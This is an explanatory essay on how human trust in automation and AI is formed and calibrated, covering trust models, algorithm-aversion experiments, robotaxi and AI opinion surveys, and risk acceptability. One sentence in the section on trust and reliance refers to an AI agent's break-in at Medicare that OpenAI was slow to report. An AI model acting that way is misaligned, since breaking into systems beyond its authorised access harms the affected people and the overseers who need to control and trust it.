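A driver whose car has steered itself along motorways for a year without a mistake can infer little from that record about how it will handle a country road. If she knows that the car steers by lane markings, or that its designers meant it for motorways, she has a reason to take over when she turns onto a country road.

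According to Lee and See, trust that has only one basis tends to be fragile. They cite research on couples, where trust based on a partner's motives was less fragile than trust based only on the partner's reliability. If something similar is true of machines, trust in a neural network should be especially fragile, because its users can judge it by little except its record.

Lee and See add that people can trust a system without relying on it, as when an operator lacks the time to set up an automatic controller. People who trust automation are also not necessarily careless. In one experiment they cite, people who scored high on a test of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others noticed 18.7%.

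### Whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it

Some philosophers would object to saying that people trust a car. Annette Baier argued that trust differs from mere reliance because someone who trusts can be betrayed, not just disappointed. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. On this view, a passenger relies on a robotaxi, and if she trusts anyone, she trusts the people who built and run it.

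The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks people can trust objects. He says trusting something means no longer questioning it, as when a climber stops wondering whether her rope will hold.

Baier's distinction helps show whom people can reasonably resent after something goes wrong. Australians could reasonably resent OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare break-in, but resenting the agent would make little sense. The distinction also clarifies Lee and See's third basis for trust, a system's purpose. A machine has no goodwill, so trust in its purpose is trust in its designers. But the experiments on trust mostly measure whether people expect a system to do its task well, and people can expect that of a machine whichever philosopher is right.

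### A model of how trust rises and falls

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust in a robot with two numbers, a and b:

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Each time the robot succeeds, a increases by a fixed amount, and each time it fails, b increases by another fixed amount. The starting values represent the person's attitude before she has any experience of the robot. (Formally, a and b define a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values from 0 to 1, and the formula gives its average.)

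Guo and Yang estimate the two amounts separately for each person, and for most people a failure counts for more than a success. In this invented example, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure has a weight of 5:

| What happens | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| She starts using the robot | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| It succeeds ten times | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| It fails once | 16 | 9 | 0.64 |
| It succeeds twenty more times | 36 | 9 | 0.80 |

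One failure undoes most of what ten successes achieved, and it takes twenty more to make up for it.

The model also predicts where trust will end up. If the robot succeeds a fraction r of the time, trust gradually settles at:

r × success weight ÷ (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With equal weights, this equals r, so her trust settles at the robot's reliability. With weights of 1 for successes and 5 for failures, her trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. If 0.64 means that she expects it to succeed 64% of the time, she will undertrust it however long she uses it. If failures harm her more than successes help her, she has a reason to rely on the robot less, but not to expect it to fail more often.

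Long experience also makes trust slow to change. If the robot had succeeded 100 times at the start instead of ten, her trust would be 0.96, and one failure would lower it only to 0.92. Now suppose that a software update makes the robot fail half the time. After ten tasks with five failures, her trust would still be 0.79. (Guo and Yang assume that the robot's reliability stays the same, so they did not test this case.)

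The data for testing the model came from 39 people who each steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The drones also flagged threats, with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and reported their trust after each one. To predict one person's trust, the model used data from the other 38, that person's first ten reports, and every tenth report after that.

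Guo and Yang's model had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The error rose to 0.085 when the model received a new trust report only every 25 trials. The fit is good, but Guo and Yang did not compare the model with the simplest forecast, that trust stays at the level the person last reported. This makes it hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the formula and how much from asking people again.

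The model also fits some people much better than others. Guo and Yang call those it fits "Bayesian decision makers". Others were "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, or "disbelievers", whose trust was low throughout. Four people reported almost no trust in nearly every trial, whatever the drones did.

### What people do after seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Trust in a program matters most when someone has to choose between it and her own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well business students had done, from information in their applications. Participants could bet on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, and earned a dollar for each forecast that was close enough. Before choosing, some of them saw 15 practice forecasts with the correct answers. *An example data analysis*, which reproduces the results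 of the first study from the original data, gives these counts:

| What participants saw before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

The model was more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 22 percentiles in the paid round compared with their 27. Seeing the model's mistakes still made most participants reject it, although seeing their own mistakes hardly affected their choice.

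The same thing happened when people bet on another person's forecasts instead of their own, although they chose the model more often in that case. It also happened when the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, where the model made about half as much error as people did. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated that study with 1,036 people and got the same result. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model do better.

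Dietvorst and colleagues call this "algorithm aversion" and treat it as an error. The choice was an error, because it cost participants money, but the loss of trust may have been partly justified. The experimenters had described the model as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts". Participants then saw it miss by 23 percentiles on average, so those who had expected better were right to trust it less.

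Participants' confidence ratings support this reading. Those who had seen the model perform were, on average, about as confident in its forecasts as in their own, yet most bet on their own. Their trust in the model may have become better calibrated even as their choices got worse, because their own larger mistakes didn't lower their confidence in themselves. The Beta model can't represent this, since it tracks trust in the machine but not self-confidence.

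### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. They measured how far people move towards advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a man weighs 70 kg, receives advice that he weighs 80 kg, and changes her answer to 74 kg. She moved 4 of the 10 kg toward the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people.

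The two results are more compatible than their names suggest. In the business-school study, nearly two-thirds of participants who had not seen the model perform also chose it. People may readily accept an algorithm's advice until they see it make mistakes.

Whether people prefer AI to humans also depends on the kind of decision. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (Cohen's d) when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. For example, someone might want software to check her credit card for fraud but a person to advise her about her divorce.

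*Not all AI is created equal*, another meta-analysis from 2025, covers 440 results from 76,142 people. It reports a smaller average resistance to AI (d = −0.21) and argues that this resistance changes quickly and often results from the way researchers study it. Only 67 of the 440 results measured what people did, as opposed to what they thought or intended. A person who says she would never take medical advice from a program may still ask one about a rash.

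These averages don't measure calibration. Preferring either the algorithm or the available human is a mistake if the other does better. To find out whether people's trust is calibrated, researchers have to vary the quality of the advice and see whether people's use of it changes accordingly.

### How a little control raises acceptance

If people dislike being unable to correct an algorithm, they might be more willing to use one whose output they can change. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to forecast how high school students had scored on a maths test. Participants learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

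In another study, with 816 people, the researchers varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

The three groups that could adjust the forecasts did not differ significantly, so a tiny amount of control attracted about as many people as a larger amount. Most participants did not use all the control they had. Those who could change forecasts by up to 2 percentiles changed them by 1.33 on average.

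Such a small adjustment can hardly correct a bad forecast. If a student scored at the 80th percentile and the model predicted the 55th, a participant who noticed the problem could raise the forecast only to the 57th. Participants with some control made more accurate forecasts as a group because more of them used the model, even though their changes often made its forecasts worse.

In one version of the experiment, participants who could change ten of the model's twenty forecasts by any amount chose to use the model 77% of the time, compared with 47% for those who couldn't change any, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Some made large changes that made the forecasts worse, and those who rejected the model made especially poor forecasts.

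A further study of 818 people separated the effect of having control from the effect of choosing the model by assigning some people to use its forecasts unchanged and letting others adjust them. People who could change the forecasts freely were more satisfied with the process than those who could not change them at all, although their final forecasts were less accurate. After everyone learned their results, only those without control became significantly less satisfied and less confident. For the next round, 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not.

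Wider use is good if the system is better than its users. Suppose a hospital has a program that predicts infections better than its doctors do. If more doctors use it because they can adjust each risk score by two points, patients will probably benefit. But if the program is worse than the doctors, the same feature might lead them to follow advice that is worse than their own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this, because their models always did better than the participants, and they say they can't be sure that people would accept a much less accurate model.

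Either way, the doctors' satisfaction is poor evidence that they control the program. If a doctor knows something that should change a patient's score by thirty points, a two-point limit on adjustments prevents the program from responding to it. Dietvorst and colleagues mention research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to forecasts reduced error but their small ones didn't help. Where people have information that the program lacks, a tight limit may therefore prevent the only adjustments that would help.

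Researchers have also tried other ways of reducing aversion to algorithms. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 89 results from 32 experiments and reports a modest overall effect of 0.23. This figure measures how much the methods increase acceptance, but doesn't show whether people learned when to reject an algorithm.

### Weeks and months of use

Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments on business students took about 20 minutes, and Guo and Yang's participants finished in an hour. People use cars and AI assistants for years, and their trust may change in ways that a short experiment can't detect. In *The more you know*, a study of highly automated driving, Kraus (2019) still described research on the psychological process of calibration as rather scarce.

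Lee and See describe older field research by Shoshana Zuboff on workers whose plants introduced computers. The workers' trust began with trial and error, then came to depend on understanding how the technology operated, and finally became a kind of faith. Faith saves workers effort, but those who have stopped checking the system will be slow to notice when it gets worse.

Something similar seems to happen in cars. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reported a four-week trial in which 20 people drove cars with different levels of assistance. After a month, drivers whose cars could keep themselves in the centre of the lane were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as holding a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. This is evidence of greater reliance, and probably of greater trust, but the sample was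 small. The Tesla drivers in Suryana's study also reported that their readiness to intervene changed as they drove.

Anthropic's records of its coding agent cover much longer use. Experienced users approve individual actions less often and interrupt the agent more. This could be calibration, if they have learned which tasks the agent does well and save their attention for the rest. They could also be trusting the agent too much and correcting it only occasionally. The records aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. They also leave out people who lost trust and stopped using the agent, so trust may appear to grow with experience partly because disappointed users have left.

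To distinguish calibration from habit, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, including those who stop using the system, and record when it was right and wrong. A software update during the study would help, because people with calibrated trust should change how they use the system if it becomes better or worse.

### What restores trust after a failure

In the Beta model, trust recovers slowly, and only through further successes. But people also respond to information about why a system failed and what has changed since. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes as people can. Showing people that an algorithm does learn makes them more willing to use it.

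Whether people should be more willing to use an algorithm depends on what it has learned. A general claim that it improves over time doesn't show that it will avoid the mistake that put them off. After Waymo announced a fix to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses, a parent might reasonably have trusted the cars more. But more violations followed, so a parent who thought the problem was solved trusted them too much.

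Dietvorst and colleagues showed in their last study that letting people adjust an algorithm also protects their trust in it. They count it as a benefit that satisfaction became "more impervious to performance feedback". This was a benefit in their experiment because the model was better than its users, who would otherwise have abandoned it. But trust that doesn't respond to performance can be calibrated only by luck. If the model had been worse than its users, they would have needed that feedback to find out.

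Sometimes it is better not to restore a user's trust. Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot that detects an unexpected fall in its owner's trust could use "trust recovery strategies". They also describe an elderly man who goes to a medical check-up because his robot reminded him, but the doctor has moved the appointment and the robot hasn't updated the calendar. They say that after many experiences with the robot, his trust will probably be better calibrated and he may no longer follow its reminders blindly. If the robot won back his full trust without fixing the calendar, he would go to the doctor on the wrong day again.

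A better repair would be for the robot's maker to tell him that the robot misses changes the doctor's office makes by telephone, but that its pill reminders are unaffected. He could then keep relying on it for his pills and call the office before each appointment. This is what Lee and See mean by specific trust, and it would make him safer even if his overall trust stayed lower than before.

Researchers could test a method of repairing trust by using it with two groups of users after the same failure, when the system's makers have fixed the fault for only one group. If both groups regain the same trust and keep it with continued use, the method persuades users without calibrating their trust. If their trust were calibrated, both groups might start out equally hopeful, but the group with the unfixed system should soon trust it less.

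## How public acceptance changes over years

The owner of a home robot can learn from its mistakes, but most people with an opinion about robotaxis have never been in one. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. People who haven't ridden in one judge from the news and what they see on the street. Their opinions matter because they elect the people who decide whether the cars may operate.

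### Risks people choose and risks others impose

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from accident records how much risk a society accepts. Starr, in *Social benefit versus technological risk*, assumed that societies reach an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its cost in lives by trial, error and correction. If so, the death rates that people live with show what they accept. He drew three conclusions:

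1. The public accepts voluntary risks, such as skiing, that are roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
2. People seem to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.
3. The acceptable risk (R) grows roughly with the cube of the benefit (B), or R ∝ B³, so an activity with twice the benefit may be eight times as dangerous.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, recalculated these relationships from Starr's data. For voluntary activities, the best-fitting exponent was 1.8 instead of 3. For involuntary ones it was about 6, but they left out natural hazards, which have no benefit, so that curve was fitted to only three points (cars, airlines and electric power). The two curves also cross, so no single ratio separates voluntary from involuntary risks. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, and a different but equally reasonable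 method gave about $100.

Otway and Cohen thought that choice and personal control affect what people accept, but they objected to the number and to the idea that accident records reveal preferences. The records show the risks people actually ran, which may differ from the risks they perceived and acted on. Someone who took up smoking in 1930, for example, had not agreed to a risk of lung cancer she had never heard of.

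Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk is still useful for robotaxis, because passengers choose the risk but cyclists riding beside the car do not. Most surveys, however, measure only whether people would ride in one.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In a study published in 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies for risk or benefit, and to say how much safer each would have to be to be acceptable. Participants also rated nine characteristics of each risk, such as whether people can control it. Two factors explained most of the pattern. "Dread" covers risks that are catastrophic, deadly and instinctively frightening, and "unknown risk" covers those that are new, delayed or poorly understood.

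Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans. These are four of their 30 items:

| Item | Perceived risk (lowest-ranked item = 10) | Controllable (1 = no, 7 = yes) | Dread (1 to 7) | How many times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
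| Commercial aviation | 34 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

(The last column comes from the participants who had rated risks. A figure below 1 means that they would tolerate more risk than there is now.)

Much of the original study held up. The two groups ranked the 30 risks in a similar order (rank correlation 0.83), and the same two factors explained the ratings. Dread had become more important, and it now depended more on whether a risk was involuntary and uncontrollable.

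In the 1978 study, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they considered greater, and they tolerated somewhat more risk from activities they considered beneficial. Fox-Glassman and Weber later found neither relationship. Their sample was small and more varied than the original one, so their result doesn't refute the earlier findings, but it weakens the evidence that people accept a risk once they see the benefits.

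Airline passengers have almost no control over a risk that many of them dread, yet participants would have tolerated a slightly riskier airline industry. They wanted cars, which they can steer, to be about eight times safer. Lack of control therefore makes a risk more frightening but not necessarily unacceptable. This finding is mildly encouraging for robotaxi companies, although airlines took decades to earn their reputation for safety.

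### Whether trust is lost faster than it is gained

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that conflicts over technology come less from public ignorance than from distrust of the people who manage the risks. He also argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the "asymmetry principle". When he asked people how events at a nuclear plant would affect their trust, they said bad news would affect it much more than good news.

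Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry between good and bad news when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But the British public already disliked such food, so bad news may have had more effect partly because it confirmed what people believed. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's initial trust mattered, as did whether the news was good or bad.

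Studies of more than one technology support the asymmetry, but its size depends on what people thought beforehand. It resembles the model of individual trust in which one failure outweighs several successes. Unlike a single user, though, the public hears about failures on the news and hardly ever hears about uneventful rides, so bad news could dominate even if people weighed each event fairly. These studies asked people to predict or report their reactions to particular pieces of news, but only repeated surveys can show how long a loss of trust lasts.

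### Ten years of asking about self-driving cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, has regularly asked US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust* notes that AAA changed its method, so its figures are comparable only from 2021 onwards, and so the table has two separate series.

| When AAA asked | Afraid to ride | What had happened since the previous survey |
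|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% | |
| Early 2017 | 75% or 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March |
| Early 2019 | 71% | Waymo began a small taxi service near Phoenix |
| *New method* | | |
| 2021 | 54% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| January 2023 | 68% | A Tesla driver blamed the car's software for a pile-up |
| Early 2024 | 66% | A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 |
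| 2025 | 61% | Robotaxis spread to more cities |

For early 2017, Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives three-quarters, while Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018) gives 78%.

Fear of self-driving cars rose after the Uber death, by ten points in about four months, and had hardly fallen a year later. The survey doesn't show how much of the rise was due to that crash rather than to other accidents in the news, such as a fatal Tesla crash the same month. AAA's Greg Brannon suggested in Insurance Journal (2019) that attention to such incidents might be keeping fear high, or that people might fear the unknown.

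Public fear of self-driving cars did not rise after the Cruise incident. Another car had knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company never resumed its driverless taxi service, but fear was two points lower in AAA's next survey. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports the earlier jump to 68%. According to CBT News, AAA did those interviews from 13 to 17 January 2023, nearly nine months before the Cruise incident.

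Autoblog (2024) links that jump to the Tesla pile-up in San Francisco at Thanksgiving 2022. The link is plausible, but nobody has shown it, and the Tesla's driver was supposed to supervise the car. Perhaps the Cruise incident changed little because the people who are frightened by such news were already afraid.

Fear of self-driving cars has fallen slightly since robotaxis spread. It fell 5 points between AAA's 2024 and 2025 surveys, but that change could be due to chance. The 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book. If the 2024 survey was about as large, chance could produce a difference of about 6 points (√(4.4² + 4.4²) ≈ 6.2). InsideEVs reports that the share of people who would trust the cars rose from 9% to 13%, but remained below the 15% of 2022.

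The series mostly fits the asymmetry principle. Fear rose by 13 points in one year and fell by 7 over the next two. An exception was 2017, when fear fell by at least 12 points in less than a year without any obvious good news.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety runs a separate survey, which has asked the same questions every summer since 2019 and includes only licensed drivers with some knowledge of vehicle automation. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose over those years, while comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars declined. AAA's main series, by contrast, shows fear falling since 2023. The results differ partly because the foundation compares a longer period.

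Drivers in the foundation's survey increasingly preferred "Level 2" automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises. They considered it safer and trusted it more. But drivers supervising this kind of automation on a test track watched an obstacle approach and hit it anyway, so a system that makes people feel safer may not protect them.

### People who have ridden and people who haven't

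Riders are far more positive than everyone else. In Pew's survey, 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. Of those who had ridden in one, 72% would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of the others. (Their figures are higher than Pew's because they include people who were only "somewhat" comfortable.)

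People who already like the idea of self-driving cars are more likely to try one, so a favorable view among riders doesn't prove that the ride changed their minds. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education. People aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden in one as those aged 65 and over.

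Selection alone could produce the whole difference. Take 1,000 people who match the survey, of whom 70 have ridden:

| | Comfortable | Not comfortable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have ridden | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Have not ridden | 195 | 735 | 930 |
| Total | 245 | 755 | 1,000 |

The table would look the same if no ride had changed anybody's mind, but 20% of the comfortable people had taken a ride (50 of 245) and only 2.6% of the uncomfortable ones had (20 of 755). This is plausible, since few people pay for a ride that frightens them.

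Riders' own accounts suggest that selection is not the whole explanation. In a survey by Cox Automotive, a company that serves the car trade, 83% of riders said their view had improved after a ride, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). But they were recalling their earlier opinion, and most people who would have hated the ride had not taken one. Cox's sample may also be unusual, because 18% had used a robotaxi, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, more than double Batur and Pendyala's figure. A better test would offer free rides to randomly chosen people and survey both those who received the offer and those who did not.

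Surveying a city's residents over time avoids part of the problem, because it includes people who never ride. In San Francisco, where robotaxis are common, the political group GrowSF found that voters' support for them rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, a much larger change than in AAA's national survey. However, GrowSF favours the technology, and many people in the city work in the field.

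Experience does not seem to affect how much control people want. Three-quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and as many wanted communities to have a say in the use of AI in transport. Riders were as likely as non-riders to want both, even though the robotaxis they had ridden gave them no way to drive.

### The safety record and the demand for more

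The best evidence on robotaxi safety is about Waymo's cars, and most of it comes from the company itself. In 2025 Waymo researchers published a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. In Waymo's later tally, which covers 127 million miles through September 2025, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was about 90%.

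The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo employees, studied liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers did. The claims and the crash reports therefore agree, but neither analysis was independent of Waymo. The results also don't extend to other companies' cars, or to motorways, where Waymo has had trouble with construction zones.

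None of this shows that the cars cause fewer deaths. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have only one or two deaths in 127 million miles. To be 95% confident of a lower rate, a company would need about 250 million miles without a single death (3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million). The death rate on city streets also differs from the national average.

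Even a car that is clearly safer than the average driver may not satisfy people. In Cox's survey, 64% of those who had never taken a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. In three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan attributed this demand partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. A woman who thinks she has half as many crashes as the average driver will see no benefit in a car that is 30% safer than average. Shariff and colleagues found these biases hard to overcome and warned that the biases could delay a technology that saves lives.

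*A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) describes an AAA survey in which 73% of drivers considered themselves better than average. They could all be right. If ten drivers in a hundred have eleven crashes each and the other ninety have one each, the average is two, and 90% of drivers are better than that. A sober, attentive driver is right to want a car that beats her own record, not just an average that includes drunk drivers.

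But that argument applies only to someone deciding whether to let a car drive for them. A pedestrian can't choose who drives past her, so the average driver is the right comparison for her, and a car that is 30% safer reduces her risk by 30%. If regulators kept robotaxis off the road until the most confident drivers were satisfied, pedestrians would also face a higher risk in the meantime.

### Using AI without trusting it

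People can avoid robotaxis more easily than they can avoid AI at work, and surveys show AI use rising while trust falls. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, people had become less trusting and more worried as use increased.

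In the United States, ChatGPT use and concern about AI have both risen. Pew found that the share of US adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. In a separate Pew series, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, with most of the increase between 2022 and 2023. Across 25 countries in 2025, Pew found a median of 34% who were more concerned than excited and 16% who were more excited than concerned.

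Use of a system is not a reliable measure of trust in it. An employee may use a program only because her manager expects it, and she may rely on it more than her stated attitude suggests. In the Melbourne study, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

Attitudes also vary between countries, as does what people have seen of the technology. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

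### Nuclear power as a test of familiarity

Familiarity does not always bring acceptance, as nuclear power shows. In Fischhoff and colleagues' study, published a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, participants gave it the highest perceived risk of all 30 items. In 2013, after the public had lived with it for nearly four more decades, it ranked second, behind handguns, and participants still considered it the most dreaded and least controllable item on the list.

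Support for nuclear power has changed far more than its perceived risk has. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured it in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. Gallup linked the low point to cheap fuel, which made alternatives seem less necessary. Americans' familiarity with nuclear power had not fallen and risen in the same way. The Fukushima accident in March 2011 had little effect on support in the United States, which was 57% in the week before it and 57% a year later. Other countries reacted very differently, and Germany decided within months to close its plants.

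Familiarity and an absence of accidents aren't enough to sustain public acceptance. People may tolerate a technology they consider dangerous while they need what it provides, and withdraw their support when they no longer need it. This fits Starr's idea that benefits matter, though not his formula. It also suggests that support for robotaxis could fall without any crash, for example if fares rose or many drivers lost their jobs.

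Concern about jobs already affects public opinion of driverless cars. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of an earlier Pew survey of 4,631 adults. About 85% expected the cars to eliminate jobs, and 46% expected them to widen the income gap, while 6% expected them to narrow it. People who knew more about the cars were more willing to ride in them but also more likely to expect these harms, so better information would not simply turn opponents into supporters.

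### What no survey can show

Surveys measure a technology's acceptance but not its acceptability, since they can't show whether people have good reason to accept it. The philosopher Behnam Taebi argued in 2017 that governments tend to focus on acceptance and so overlook moral problems, especially when a technology's risks cross borders or affect future generations.

His main example is a repository where several countries would bury their nuclear waste together. Suppose a town agrees to host it in return for jobs and a new hospital. A survey might find that nearly everyone there approves, but it would not show whether the town agreed only because it was poor, or whether it is acceptable for rich countries to pay others to take their waste. It also can't include the people who will live above the waste in a thousand years.

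Robotaxis could likewise become popular without being acceptable. Even if three-quarters of a city came to like them, the cars might still detect some pedestrians less well than others, or the companies might test new software in neighbourhoods whose residents had little influence. Unpopularity doesn't make a technology unacceptable either. Most Americans would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, but if the cars really injure far fewer people than human drivers do, that discomfort is a weak reason to keep them off the road.

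Taebi does not conclude that ethicists should decide without the public. An ethical analysis that leaves out the views of those affected can miss harms that only they know about. A wheelchair user may point out that a robotaxi has no driver to help her with the ramp, which an expert on crash statistics might never consider. Polls can also show what people say they would need to accept a technology. *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a poll by the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, in which 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. And 74% wanted manufacturers to disclose the conditions in which their cars can operate safely and keep them within those limits.

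Taebi proposes combining the two kinds of evidence through John Rawls's method of wide reflective equilibrium. People compare their judgements about particular cases with moral principles and background theories, and revise whichever seem least defensible until all three fit together. Someone might start from the principle that a technology is acceptable if it reduces total deaths, then find that she can't accept a self-driving car that saves many passengers but kills more cyclists than human drivers do. She could add a principle about fairness to people who gain nothing from the car, or decide that her reaction was mistaken.

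Two careful people may reach different answers through this process, so it won't settle every dispute over robotaxis. But they have to give reasons that others can examine, unlike a survey respondent who ticks "not at all comfortable."
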